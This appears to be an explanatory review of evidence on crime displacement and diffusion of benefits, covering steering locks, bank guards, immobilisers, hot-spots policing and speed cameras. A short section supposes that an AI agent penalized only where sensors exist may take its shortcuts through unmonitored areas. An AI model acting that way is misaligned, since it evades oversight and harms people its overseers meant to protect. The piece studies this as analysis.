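# Does Harm Move When Only Some Places Are Monitored? Evidence from Crime Prevention and Speed Enforcement

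## Displacement, diffusion and partial monitoring

A driver doing 130 km/h on a motorway with a limit of 120 sees a speed camera, brakes to 118, passes the camera and accelerates again. The threat of a fine has slowed the car at the camera, but the effect on the road as a whole depends on the next few kilometres, where nothing measures the car's speed. The driver may return to 130, speed up to 140 to make up the lost seconds, or keep to the limit for a while in case there is another camera.

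Most enforcement is concentrated in some places, because police forces cannot put an officer on every street and road authorities cannot put a camera on every bend. Criminologists have argued since the 1970s about whether a penalty that applies only in some places reduces harm or moves it elsewhere. That debate has mostly been about burglary, theft and street crime. Road safety researchers faced the same problem with speed cameras and developed their own vocabulary for it.

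### Displacement

Displacement is harm that shifts to another place, time or target because someone penalized or blocked it at the original one. The main difficulty is showing that the penalty or block caused the shift. If burglaries rise on one street after police start to patrol the next, the extra burglaries count as displacement only if they would not have happened without the patrol.

According to Barnes's *Defining and Optimizing Displacement*, Thomas Reppetto introduced the term "displacement" to criminology in 1976 and described five kinds. Barr and Pease added a sixth, offender displacement, in 1990.

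- Place: a burglar leaves a street that police have begun to patrol and breaks into houses half a mile away.
- Time: a pickpocket waits for a police patrol to end, an example from the European Crime Prevention Network, EUCPN (2022).
- Target: universities warn their students about pickpockets, and the pickpockets turn to elderly people instead (also an example from EUCPN).
- Method: a thief who finds a new lock on the front door forces a window.
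- Type of offence: a burglar gives up on houses and starts stealing cars.
- Offender: police arrest a drug seller, and someone else takes over the corner.

Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for police, calls the last of these replacement rather than displacement, a term he keeps for changes that offenders make so that they can go on offending. For anyone adding up total harm, the difference is mostly one of labels, because someone is still selling on the corner.

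Other disagreements about the definition matter more. A burglar might hear that police have arrested another burglar in a neighbourhood and decide to work somewhere else. Barnes would count this as displacement even though nobody physically stopped the burglar, while some of the criminologists he cites would count only people whom the measure itself had blocked.

Researchers also have to decide how long after a crime is prevented another offence can still count as displacement. Barnes notes that Bennett and Wright, who studied burglars in the 1980s, treated a burglar as displaced only if he would normally commit another offence on the same day. At the other extreme, Barnes imagines young criminals who rob convenience stores because alarms and better safes had made bank burglary too hard before they started offending, which could be called displacement across a generation. Displacement can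 seem to happen almost never or always, depending on how narrowly it is defined, so two people who disagree about how common it is may be counting different things.

### Diffusion of benefits

An intervention can also reduce harm at places or times it did not cover, which is called diffusion of benefits. Clarke and Weisburd introduced the term in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994). They thought that worry about displacement had led researchers to overlook its opposite. Others had already noticed the effect under various names, including the "multiplier", "free rider" and "free bonus" effects, and Clarke and Weisburd wanted one term with one definition.

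Their definition covers places, times, people and types of crime outside the programme's target. If police patrol a shopping street on Fridays and thefts fall on Saturdays too, the benefit has spread in time. Guerette's example of a benefit spreading to another type of crime is a project against commercial burglary that also reduces shoplifting.

Clarke and Weisburd exclude some welcome results from diffusion. Suppose police close down a red-light district and burglaries in the area fall too, because the burglars no longer have a reason to go there. Clarke and Weisburd class this as a side effect, since the closure led to it in an obvious way. They wanted to explain the odder case, in which crime falls at a place where the measure changed nothing.

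A nearby change in crime counts as diffusion, as with displacement, only if the intervention caused it. If crime is already falling across a whole city, a patrol may not have caused a fall on the next street.

### Net effect and coverage

The net effect of an intervention is the change in harm at the monitored places plus the change everywhere else:

net effect = change at monitored places + change everywhere else

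A negative number means less total harm. The invented figures below show why the first term alone is not enough. In every row, the police treat one street, where yearly crimes fall from 100 to 60. The surrounding streets start with a total of 200 crimes a year.

| What happens elsewhere | Treated street | Surrounding streets | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits diffuse | 100 → 60 | 200 → 185 | −55 |
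| Nothing changes | 100 → 60 | 200 → 200 | −40 |
| Some crime moves | 100 → 60 | 200 → 225 | −15 |
| All of it moves | 100 → 60 | 200 → 240 | 0 |
| Crime elsewhere rises by more than the fall | 100 → 60 | 200 → 255 | +15 |

An official who counted crimes only on the treated street would report a 40% fall in all five cases, but the totals range from a large improvement to a worsening. Even in the middle row, where some crime moves, the town has 15 fewer crimes than before, which is a partial success.

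Displacement and diffusion can also happen together. Suppose 25 crimes move to the surrounding streets, but 25 others are prevented there because some offenders now avoid the whole area. The surrounding total stays at 200, so the figures are the same as in the row where nothing changed.

No one measures harm everywhere outside the treated place. Researchers usually look for displacement or diffusion in a catchment area, a zone around the treated place where they would expect either to appear. The displacement quotient compares the change in that zone with the change at the treated place.

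Crime counts are also only a rough measure of harm. Guerette calls displacement "benign" when the crime that moves does less damage than the crime it replaces, as when robbers take to petty theft, or when a drug market leaves a residential street for a remote one. It is "malign" when the move makes matters worse, for example by shifting crime onto more vulnerable people. A row with a net effect of zero could therefore hide a real fall or rise in harm. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, similarly argues that displacement alone does not mean a measure has failed, and that evaluators should compare the harm it produced with the harm it prevented.

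Coverage is the share of places, times or states in which a harmful act would be detected and penalized. If a town has 500 street segments (stretches of street between two junctions), and officers watch 25 of them around the clock and would catch any offence there, coverage is 5%. If they watch those 25 for only six hours a day, coverage drops to 1.25% of the town's segment-hours.

Coverage differs from the share of harm that used to happen in the covered places, which can be far larger. Those 25 segments, for example, might account for a third of the town's crime. It also differs from what people believe is covered. Drivers may well brake for an empty camera box, even though it adds nothing to coverage.

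### Hot spots policing

A hot spot is a small place, such as a street segment, with an unusually large share of an area's crime. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, advises in *Hot spots policing* (2022) that a hot spot should be small enough for an officer standing in the centre to see most of it. A single building or bus stop can qualify.

Hot spots policing concentrates police effort on such places. In the best-known version, uniformed officers travel unpredictably between hot spots and stay briefly at each, ideally for 10 to 16 minutes according to the College. Since officers may turn up at any moment, a would-be offender has reason to think the place has become riskier, even when no officer is in sight.

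Police can also try to change the conditions that make a place attractive for crime, which is called problem-oriented policing. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, describe a drug market on a badly lit corner, with an abandoned building where drugs can be hidden and a main road that brings customers. Officers can arrest sellers there for months without much effect on the trade, because the corner keeps attracting new sellers. Better lighting or boarding up the building would make the corner less attractive to them.

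The streets outside such a programme still have police. In the studies that Braga and colleagues reviewed, the comparison places still received routine patrols and investigations. So when crime research compares monitored and unmonitored places, it is usually comparing extra policing with ordinary policing. An offender who moves one street over faces a lower risk of being caught, but still some risk.

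### Speed cameras, kangaroos and halos

The edge of the monitored area is much sharper with a fixed speed camera. A point speed camera measures a vehicle's speed at one spot, and a few metres further on the chance of a fine from that camera is zero. Many of these cameras sit in a box on a pillar, and police also operate mobile ones from vehicles. *Overt vs. covert speed cameras in combination with delayed vs. immediate feedback* (Marciano, Setter and Norman, 2015) distinguishes overt cameras, which drivers can see, from covert ones, which are camouflaged or in unmarked positions. The distinction matters because drivers can brake for a camera only if they know where it is.

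An average-speed camera is really a pair of cameras. NZTA's *How average speed safety cameras work*, a factsheet from New Zealand's transport agency, sets out the procedure. The first camera records the time at which a vehicle passes, and the second, some distance down the road, does the same. Software matches the number plates in the two images to confirm that they show the same vehicle, and then applies a formula:

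average speed (km/h) = distance (metres) × 3.6 ÷ time (seconds)

The 3.6 converts metres per second into kilometres per hour. Suppose the cameras are 5,000 metres apart on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. A car travelling at exactly the limit takes 180 seconds to get from one to the other. A car that takes 160 seconds has averaged 112.5 km/h. An enforcement officer reviews the case before any ticket goes out. If the limit changes along the way, the system compares the car's average with the highest average a driver could reach while obeying every limit.

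The speed at either camera hardly matters here, because the calculation uses the whole journey between them. The pair therefore covers the full five kilometres, while a point camera covers a few metres. However, it penalizes a high average speed, not each moment of speeding. Drivers normally know when they are on such a stretch because, according to Highways England's *Average speed enforcement cameras*, there are "Average speed check" signs wherever the cameras operate. Other names include point-to-point enforcement and section control, and *Section control* adds the Dutch "trajectory control" and the Italian "Tutor".

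Drivers who slow down before a point speed camera and speed up after it, like the driver at the start, show what road researchers call the kangaroo effect. Marciano and colleagues trace the name to work by Elvik in 1997. De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioural effects of fixed speed cameras on motorways*, describe the pattern as a V, its shape on a graph of speed against distance.

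Usage varies, though. *Impact of Speed Limit Enforcement Cameras on Speed Behavior* (Amancio, Gadda and colleagues, 2024) uses "kangaroo jump" for the brief drop in speed at the camera, and "compensation effect" for a drop followed by an increase.

The kangaroo effect, in which drivers brake for a camera and accelerate after it, does not always displace speeding. Suppose a driver did 130 km/h along the whole road before the camera was installed. If the driver now slows to 118 at the camera and then returns to 130, there is slightly less speeding on the road and none has moved. If the driver instead does 140 for the next two kilometres to make up time, some speeding has moved, and total speeding could rise or fall. Comparing speeds at and beyond the camera is not enough to distinguish these cases, because the driver accelerates in both. A researcher also has to compare speeds beyond the camera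 with speeds at the same spot before the camera was installed.

The halo effect is the road version of diffusion, in which speeds stay lower beyond the place or time of enforcement. Elliott and Broughton (2005), in *How methods and levels of policing affect road casualty rates*, distinguish two kinds. The distance halo is how far past the enforcement site drivers continue to drive more slowly. The time halo is how long speeds at a site stay lower after the police leave. Some criminologists use "halo effect" for any diffusion of benefits, which can mislead readers who move between the two fields.

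### Penalties for AI agents

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its designers may reward it for doing the task and separately give it a cost function, which penalizes some of its actions or some of the situations ("states") it can be in. If a delivery robot is penalized for passing too close to people only in corridors with sensors, it may learn to keep its distance everywhere, or it may take its shortcuts through the other corridors. Researchers can formalize this choice as a constrained decision problem.

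## The case that penalized harm moves elsewhere

A patrol or a lock changes an offender's situation but not what the offender wants. Someone who burgles houses for money needs just as much money after police start watching the street. This is the intuition behind the fear of displacement, which Reppetto's 1976 paper, *Crime Prevention and the Displacement Phenomenon*, made a standard topic in criminology. Sceptics of locks and patrols went on to argue that if offenders are determined, mobile and flexible, and a modern city is full of things to steal, blocking one opportunity just sends them to the next. On this view, only social programmes that change people's motives can reduce crime.

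Economists can reach a similar conclusion without assuming much about offenders' characters. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) argues that people offend when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and effort. In the simplest version, the expected penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the severity of the punishment. Becker was mainly interested in how much a society should spend on catching and punishing people, but an offender's alternatives also include committing the same offence a street away, where the chance of arrest is lower.

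### Stay, move or stop

To make the argument precise, suppose someone is deciding whether to commit a harmful act at a place where monitoring has just begun.

- b1 is what the act is worth to the person at the watched place.
- P is the expected penalty there.
- b2 is what the act is worth elsewhere, after allowing for the ordinary risk of being caught there.
- m is the cost of moving, such as travel, lost time or having to learn an unfamiliar area.

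Staying is worth b1 − P, moving is worth b2 − m, and stopping is worth zero. The person picks the largest of the three. With b1 = 10, P = 12 and b2 = 8, the result depends on the cost of moving:

| Choice | Moving is cheap (m = 3) | Moving is expensive (m = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 − 12 = −2 | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Move | 8 − 3 = 5 | 8 − 9 = −1 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Result | The harm moves | The harm stops |

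Before the watch began, staying was worth 10 in both columns, which is why the person was at that place to begin with.

In the model, raising the penalty further has no effect once a person has moved. When m = 3, the alternative is worth 5, so the person leaves as soon as P rises above 5, and raising P from 6 to 600 achieves nothing more. To reduce the harm further, the authorities would have to make moving harder, make the alternative less attractive, or start penalizing the act there too. When m = 9, the person stays despite any penalty below 10 and gives up the act above that. So the people with the best alternatives leave first, and their harm moves elsewhere.

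The model also predicts partial displacement for most real populations. Suppose 100 offenders differ only in their moving costs, which are spread evenly between 0 and 16. A penalty of 12 drives all of them from the watched place. The 50 whose moving costs are below 8 go elsewhere, and the other 50 stop offending. Evidence that only half of some crime moved is therefore consistent with the model, though it counts against the claim that all of it always moves.

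P can be an obstacle as well as a punishment. A good lock makes a theft slower, harder and more likely to fail, which affects the thief's choice in the same way a punishment would. This matters because some of the best evidence comes from security devices that protected some targets and left similar ones exposed.

### Steering locks in Britain and West Germany

A steering column lock stops a thief from steering a car without its key. All new cars in Britain had one from January 1971, under a voluntary agreement between the government and car manufacturers, but millions of older cars stayed as they were. A thief who wanted a car for the night could easily take an older one instead.

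In *Crime As Opportunity*, Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues (1976) sampled London police records from before and after the change. For 1969 and 1973, they took the last 20 cars recorded as stolen and the last 20 recorded as taken without permission at each of 23 police stations, or as many as the station had. Cars up to three years old fell from 20.9% of the 1969 sample to 5.1% of the 1973 sample, even though such cars had become slightly more common on the road. Among thefts of vans, lorries and motorcycles, which had no comparable locks, the share involving new vehicles rose slightly, so thieves had apparently not lost interest in new vehicles in general. Mayhew and colleagues estimated that the risk to a new car had fallen to about a third of its earlier level, while the risk to an old car had nearly doubled.

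Most of that doubling can't be displacement. Of every 100 cars stolen in 1969, about 21 were new and 79 were old. If the locks had prevented all 21 thefts of new cars and every thief had taken an old car instead, thefts of old cars would have risen from 79 to 100, or by about 27%. The rest of the increase most likely came from the general growth in car theft at the time. Mayhew and colleagues attributed only part of the older cars' extra risk to displacement. It's hard to say how large that part is, because nobody knows how many old cars thieves would have taken in 1973 without the locks.

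Some later accounts are less careful. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49*, part of an American guide for crime analysts, presents the British locks as one of the few documented cases in which displacement cancelled most of the gains, at least for a while. Its evidence is that the overall theft rate stayed roughly constant. But *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb 1994) reports that vehicle thefts across the country were 42% higher in 1973 than in 1969. Those figures are consistent with complete displacement on top of a rising trend, but also with much less displacement.

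West Germany left thieves with far fewer alternatives than Britain did. It required anti-theft devices on new cars and motorcycles from July 1961, and by the end of June 1962 on every car and motorcycle capable of 25 km/h or more, including those already on the road. Thefts of all motor vehicles fell by 20% between 1960 and 1963. Mayhew and colleagues reported a 62% fall in car thefts over the same period, but Webb explains that the German police statistics included motorcycles before 1963 and left them out afterwards, so much of that fall came from the change in counting.

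A 20% fall is still quite different from a 42% rise, and the German theft rate per vehicle kept falling for several more years. This fits the idea that protecting only some cars moves theft, while protecting nearly all of them prevents it. But the comparison is between two countries ten years apart, and plenty else differed between them.

Even the German rules exempted the slowest mopeds. Thefts of mopeds and motorcycles grew to 70% of all German vehicle thefts in 1980. Webb suggests that some of this may have been theft displaced from cars. The locks may also have worked badly on two-wheelers, since handlebars give a thief more leverage than a steering wheel and a light moped can be carried off. After Germany introduced a helmet law, thefts of mopeds and motorcycles dropped sharply in the 1980s, and Webb found no sign that the thieves went back to cars, which counts against the view that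 thieves always move on to other targets.

### Guards at Italian banks

Bank robbery in Italy offers a cleaner test. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni (2019), in *The Race Between Deterrence and Displacement*, used Italian Banking Association records of the location, security measures and attempted robberies of bank branches from 2000 to 2009. Robberies were common, with about 7 attempts a year per 100 branches. Around 8% of branches had a guard, who stood outside in uniform, so robbers could easily see which branches were unguarded.

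Banks hire guards where they expect robberies, so a simple comparison across the country makes guards look nearly useless. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni divided Italy into squares and compared branches within the same square, then repeated this with smaller and smaller squares. Once the squares were 25 km across or less, the estimated benefit of a guard settled at roughly 4 percentage points, though it was somewhat lower in the smallest squares. This suggests that they had accounted for most of the difference between dangerous and safe areas.

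In the study's preferred estimate, which uses 500-metre squares, a guard cuts a branch's own yearly risk by 3.4 points. An unguarded branch's risk is 1.9 points higher when all its neighbours have guards than when none do.

If one of five unguarded branches in a square gets a guard, its risk falls by 3.4 points. Each of the other four now has a guard at one of its four neighbours, so its risk rises by a quarter of 1.9 points, or about 0.5. These increases total 1.9 points, so a little over half of the prevented robberies have moved, and the combined risk of the five branches falls by 1.5 points. If the other four already had guards, the study would predict no such offset, because it found no statistically significant increase in robberies at guarded neighbours.

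This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the view, and it fits the stay-move-stop model because the robbers go to a nearby bank that has no guard. But the "over half" estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around the 1.9 points runs from about 0.2 to 3.6, so anywhere from less than a tenth of the prevented robberies to all of them could have moved.

A local wave of robberies could also confound the result. It might lead some banks to hire guards while robbers hit the unguarded banks next door, which would look like displacement. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni allowed each small area to have its own trend over time, and the estimate barely changed. That reduces the concern, although these trends could still miss a short burst of robberies.

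The effect also disappears in squares of 2 km or more. This may be because robbers rarely go far, but displacement would also be harder to detect in larger squares. In a 2 km square, the same number of displaced robberies would be spread across an average of eleven neighbouring branches, rather than the two or three in a 500-metre square.

### Immobilisers and burglar-proof homes in the Netherlands

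An engine immobiliser electronically keeps a car from starting without its key. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998, and manufacturers began to fit them a few years earlier. As with British steering locks, older cars remained unprotected. In *The Engine Immobilizer*, van Ours and Vollaard (2013) tracked thefts of 24 car models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. Because models got the device in different years, the researchers could separate its effect from the effect of a car's age and from overall changes in car theft.

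During the period when both kinds of car were on the market, the risk to a car with an immobiliser was about 51% lower than the risk to a comparable car without one. Part of that gap was there because older cars had become more dangerous to own. Their risk was about 30% higher than before protected cars came on the market, while the risk to protected cars was about 37% lower than that earlier level. (The study gives these effects as 72, 26 and 46 "percent", but they are differences in logarithms, which overstate falls and understate rises.)

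Van Ours and Vollaard subtract the displacement effect from the gap, call the remainder the net reduction in theft, and conclude that a little less than a third of the drop moved to older cars. That calculation seems too favourable, because the remainder is only the fall in risk for protected cars. The effect on total thefts also depends on how many cars have an immobiliser. If every car starts with the same risk and a quarter of them get one, the study's estimates imply 13% more thefts in total, because the 30% rise applies to the other three-quarters. With three-quarters covered, thefts fall by about 20%, and with every car covered they fall by 37%.

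That first figure is unreliable. The estimated rise for older cars is imprecise and only just distinguishable from zero, and it probably did not stay the same for a decade. Even so, a fixed percentage rise among unprotected targets matters most when coverage is low.

*Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?* (Vollaard and van Ours, 2011) studied a Dutch rule that required burglar-proof doors and windows in new homes from 1999. It compared burglary rates by the year a home was completed, using residents' reports in a national survey. Over a two-year period, burglars got into 2.15% of the homes completed between 1993 and 2000. The rule cut this rate by 0.56 percentage points, or 26%.

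If burglars had moved to older houses, older houses with many new homes nearby should have had more burglaries. Vollaard and van Ours found no clear sign of this in about 57,000 survey responses, either within neighbourhoods or across whole municipalities. They also found no significant increase in bicycle theft or theft from cars around the new homes.

One reason may be that about 95% of new Dutch homes are built in batches of 20 or more, so a burglar who gives up on one door will usually find the same kind of door on either side. Another is that many burglars seem not to have noticed the better security until they were at the window. Completed burglaries fell, but the total including failed attempts did not fall significantly, and in city centres and suburbs that total was higher for the new homes. In the model's terms, these burglars stayed and failed because they did not know that P had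 gone up.

However, the study can't rule out displacement. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni point out that the burglars might have gone further away. The estimates for bicycle theft and theft from cars were also both positive, and over a year they add up to about twice the fall in burglary. But each estimate was too uncertain to count as evidence of a shift.

### What the view needs

None of these studies establishes that all the prevented harm moved, and this seems to be typical. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12* summarizes a Dutch review of 55 studies, 22 of which found no displacement. The other 33 found some, but in each of them less crime moved than the measure had prevented. So the claim that displacement is inevitable and complete is hard to defend. It is easier to defend the claim that a large share of harm will move under certain conditions, which the model describes.

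Harm moves elsewhere only if the motive for it remains once the obstacle is in place. Someone who steals cars for a living still needs an income after immobilisers arrive, whereas someone who wants a lift home after a night out may just walk. The Dutch results fit this, as immobilisers cut theft about twice as much among the cheapest types of car, which joyriders tend to take, as among more expensive ones. Some professional thieves switched to stealing the keys first, from showrooms, changing rooms or the owner's house. A policing experiment in Bogotá also gave tentative evidence that property crime is more likely to move than violent crime.

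A strong motive alone isn't enough to move harm elsewhere, though. Mayhew and colleagues discuss the suicide rate in Birmingham, which fell by 45% between 1963 and 1969 as the gas supplied to homes became much less poisonous. Few acts have a stronger motive, yet most of the people the change protected do not seem to have turned to the other methods available.

For harm to move, offenders must also have a good substitute for the protected target, and the range of substitutes can be narrow. Mayhew and colleagues thought that a burglar who met an alarm might well try a house without one but would be unlikely to take up bank robbery, which needs a team and carries far greater risks. They called the first kind of shift "specific" displacement and the second "general", and expected to see much more of the first. Consistent with this, Maheshri and Mastrobuoni cite research showing that after robbing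 a bank in Milan, a robber's next target was another bank 90% of the time, even though banks made up only 10% of the businesses that robbers hit. An unguarded bank is apparently a much closer substitute for these robbers than a pharmacy. Offenders must also be able to tell which targets lack protection, which is why hidden car trackers have had different effects from visible ones.

Finally, moving has to be easy. It was easy for an Italian robber with another bank branch a few hundred metres away, and for a London car thief in 1973, when 63% of the city's cars still had no steering lock. How hard it is to move can also change with time. Thieves who had always hot-wired cars could do little about immobilisers at first, but about ten years later they found a way to reprogram a car's electronics so that it would start without the original key.

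## The case that prevention also reduces harm nearby

In the stay-move-stop model, offenders know where the watched area ends and what they would gain from a crime just outside it. Criminologists who expect benefits to spread doubt that real offenders know either. They also think that offenders, like most people, have habits, prefer places they know and often give up when something becomes too much trouble. On this view, a patrol on one street may well reduce crime on the next.

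### Why crime might fall where nobody is watching

Clarke and Weisburd proposed two mechanisms in their 1994 paper. One is deterrence. Offenders hear that the risk has gone up, but they don't know exactly where or for how long, so they overestimate how far the enforcement reaches. If a bus company puts cameras on a quarter of its buses, a vandal who can't tell which buses have them may leave the whole fleet alone.

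In the model, let q be the offender's estimate of the chance that the new penalty also applies at the alternative place. Moving is then worth b2 − m − qP instead of b2 − m. In the earlier example in which moving was easy, b2 was 8, m was 3 and P was 12, so moving is now worth 5 − 12q. An offender who puts q above 5/12, or about 42%, stops offending even if nobody is watching the other place.

Reducing the crime that was already happening at the other place takes a stronger belief that the police are watching there too. Someone who has always worked there doesn't have to move, so a crime there is worth 8 − 12q to them, and they stop only if they think q is above 67%. Moderate confusion about the boundary can therefore be enough to prevent displacement without reducing crime next door below its old level.

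Clarke and Weisburd's other mechanism is discouragement, which concerns effort and reward instead of the risk of being caught. Suppose half the houses on an estate get better locks. A burglar could still break into the other half, but would have to try more houses to find an easy one. The burglar may decide that the estate is not worth the trip, which also protects the houses with old locks.

Cornish and Clarke had already argued in *Understanding Crime Displacement* (1987) that criminal opportunities are not interchangeable. Each has its own mix of effort, skill, risk and reward, and a person who finds one mix attractive may have no interest in another. They saw offenders as choosing rationally, but with limited time, ability and information. In the model's terms, b2 is often much lower than b1, and offenders have to work to find out what b2 is.

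Interviews with burglars give this some support. When Bennett and Wright asked burglars what they did after something had prevented an offence, 43% said they would look for another target. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and went home for the day. A 43% rate would still mean a lot of displacement, but far less than if burglars always moved on to another house.

### Two hot spots in Jersey City

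Most early evidence on displacement came from studies designed mainly to test whether a measure worked at its target, with the surrounding streets a secondary concern. Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues made displacement the main question in *Does crime just move around the corner?* (2006). They later described the work, which they believed to be the first of its kind, in *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (2010).

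The researchers chose sites in Jersey City, New Jersey, where displacement would be easy to see. Each site had to be small, with no physical barrier around it. The surrounding streets needed enough crime for a fall to be visible, but not so much that a rise would go unnoticed. They also preferred crimes that people commit for money, because those offenders would feel the most pressure to carry on. They settled on a street prostitution area around Cornelison Avenue and a violent drug market around Storms Avenue. They dropped a third site, chosen for its burglaries, because the police had not carried out the plan there consistently.

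The police put a great deal of effort into both places. At Cornelison Avenue, two officers worked full time, and female officers posed as prostitutes in seven operations to arrest clients. The city cleaned up trouble spots, a fence went up around a wooded area, and community groups offered the women social services and addiction treatment. At Storms Avenue, a nine-officer narcotics team worked an area that previously had two officers. Prosecutors fast-tracked the cases of 21 repeat violent offenders and tried to keep them in jail before trial.

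Weisburd and colleagues drew two catchment areas around each site, one right next to the target and one further out. Officers carried maps, had orders not to bring extra policing into these areas, and had to justify any arrest they made there. Twelve trained observers watched randomly assigned street segments for 20 minutes at a time, in more than 6,000 sessions over nine months. This gave the study a measure of crime that didn't depend on anyone calling the police.

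In the first month, observed prostitution at the target fell from about three events per session to one, and drug activity fell by 55%. Braga and colleagues list the study's overall reductions as 45% for prostitution and 58% for drug crime.

The observers found no sign of displacement in either catchment area at either site. Adjusted for citywide trends in calls to the police, prostitution in the catchment areas fell by 38% to 64%, depending on the area and period, and most of these falls were statistically significant. Drug activity in the catchment areas fell by 33% to 80%, but there had been so little of it that none of these falls was significant at the 5% level. Public disorder around the drug market, such as drinking and loud disputes, fell by 43% to 64% in the catchment areas and by 48% to 62% at the target itself.

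Crime fell about as much nearby as it did at the targets. This is odd if offenders were just unsure how far the operation extended, because they should have been more worried about the streets full of police than about the streets next to them. Weisburd and colleagues suggest instead that some of the same people had been working in both places and the police had taken them off the streets for long periods. That would be a real benefit, but a camera that only issues fines would not produce it, because it would depend on locking people up.

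Something other than the operation could have reduced crime across the whole neighbourhood. The study had no comparison sites and only one month of observations from before the operation. If that month was unusually busy, every later month would look like an improvement. The researchers checked that the falls were not seasonal, but their citywide adjustment relied on emergency calls, which are quite different from what an observer sees on a street corner.

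The interviews help explain why so few people moved and why m, in the model's terms, was very high. The research team spoke to 47 people police had arrested at the prostitution site and 51 from the drug site, and an ethnographer did fieldwork in and around Cornelison Avenue. Only three of the prostitutes and six of the people from the drug site said they had moved their activities elsewhere. Most lived near where they worked. One woman said she stayed in areas she knew so that she could find someone if she needed help. For drug sellers, moving could be deadly because other sellers already controlled the good locations. "You can't deal in areas you aren't living in; it ain't your turf," one told the researchers.

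However, everyone interviewed had been caught at the target sites, so people who moved early and stayed away were less likely to be in the sample. The interviews therefore probably understate how many moved. The ethnographer's work and the street observations reduce this problem, at least for the nearby blocks. Matthews (1990) heard a similar explanation in London, where street prostitutes said they had given up after a police crackdown around a park because the obvious alternative was too far away.

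Many of the Jersey City offenders adapted without moving to other areas. Some prostitutes began arranging meetings with clients in advance instead of waiting on the street, where an observer would have counted them. Several worked very late at night or very early in the morning. One tried selling drugs, but she used them herself and fell out with her supplier. So street prostitution fell partly because offenders changed their methods. Weisburd and colleagues still regard this as a gain, since there was less disorder on the street and probably less prostitution overall.

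They also found that offenders didn't know where the operation ended or how long it would last, as Clarke and Weisburd's theory of deterrence requires. The outcome was different in Buenos Aires, where police began to protect Jewish centres on 37 blocks after a terrorist attack. Car thefts on those blocks fell by 75%, according to Braga and colleagues, but the researchers who studied the change found neither displacement nor diffusion one or two blocks away. This may be because thieves could easily see which buildings had police outside and had no reason to think the next block had become riskier.

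### Reviews of situational prevention

Two sites in one city can't show how common displacement is, so criminologists have also pooled the results of many studies. Eck's 1993 review covered 33 studies, only three of which found substantial displacement. In Hesseling's Dutch review of 55 studies, six of the 22 that found no displacement reported diffusion. These early reviews mostly had to rely on the researchers' own conclusions, because few studies had published enough data to calculate how much crime had moved.

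Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means changing places or products to make crime harder, riskier or less rewarding. Examples include better locks, closed-circuit television (CCTV) and street closures. Many evaluations covered several areas or types of crime, which gave 574 observations in all. Displacement appeared in 26% of these and diffusion in 27%. Only 13 evaluations had enough data to compare the amount of crime displaced with the amount prevented. In those, when crime moved, less of it moved than the measure had prevented.

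The 26% figure combines several kinds of displacement. Crime moved to another place in 23% of the observations that tested for this, to another time in 36%, and to another kind of target in 33%. But only 5% of all observations tested for displacement in time, and 14% for displacement between targets. Researchers may test for these two kinds mainly when they suspect them, which would raise their percentages. Alternatively, offenders may find it easier to wait an hour or pick a different victim than to go somewhere new.

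### Reviews of policing

Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) asked the same question about police work in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*. They included published and unpublished evaluations of any policing effort focused on an area smaller than a city, as long as there were crime figures for a catchment area from before and after the effort. They found 44 such evaluations, 25 of which had no control area.

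The researchers who ran these 44 evaluations reported displacement in 39% of them and diffusion in 43%. These percentages are hard to compare because about half of the evaluations did not discuss diffusion, and the tally gives a trivial shift the same weight as a large one.

For a better estimate, Bowers and colleagues used the 16 studies that had crime counts for a treated area, a catchment area and a control area. For each they calculated an odds ratio:

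odds ratio = (crimes before ÷ crimes after) ÷ (control crimes before ÷ control crimes after)

An odds ratio above 1 means that crime in the catchment area fell relative to the control area. If crimes in the catchment area drop from 200 to 175 while those in the control area stay at 200, the odds ratio is 200 ÷ 175, or 1.14.

Some studies reported several results, such as one for each type of crime. Bowers and colleagues therefore calculated the average across studies twice, once using each study's most favourable result and once using its least favourable.

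- With the most favourable results, the average odds ratio was 1.39 for treated areas and 1.14 for catchment areas.
- With the least favourable results, it was 1.15 for treated areas and 1.04 for catchment areas.

The estimate of 1.04 is not statistically different from no change. Its 95% confidence interval, 0.95 to 1.13, ranges from about 5% more crime nearby to about 12% less. Even a 5% rise could matter. If the treated area would otherwise have 100 crimes and the catchment area 200, an odds ratio of 1.15 means that the police prevent 13 crimes in the treated area, while a 5% rise nearby would add about 10. The average result is encouraging, but the confidence interval doesn't rule out a lot of displacement.

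Results differed somewhat by type of policing. In the eight studies in which police mainly added officers, through patrols or crackdowns, the average odds ratio for catchment areas was 1.00, meaning no change in crime nearby. For problem-oriented and community policing it was 1.07, meaning slightly less crime nearby, though this could be chance. Extra patrols are the closest of these to pure monitoring, and the evidence suggests that they mostly don't move crime, but it gives little reason to expect them to reduce crime nearby.

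In *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014), Telep and colleagues reviewed 43 studies of areas larger than hot spots. None of the studies assigned areas to treatment at random, and the reviewers could pool the results of 20. Crime fell significantly in the treated areas, with no significant displacement or diffusion overall.

The largest of these reviews, by Braga and colleagues, included controlled studies of police-led programmes at places smaller than a neighbourhood. Their search, which ended in February 2017, found 65 studies with 78 tests, and 62 of the tests reported noteworthy falls in crime. Forty-six tests measured displacement or diffusion, and Braga and colleagues could calculate an effect size for 40 of these. The effect was in the direction of diffusion in 29 and of displacement in 11. The average effect size was 0.086 in the direction of diffusion,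 compared with 0.132 at the hot spots.

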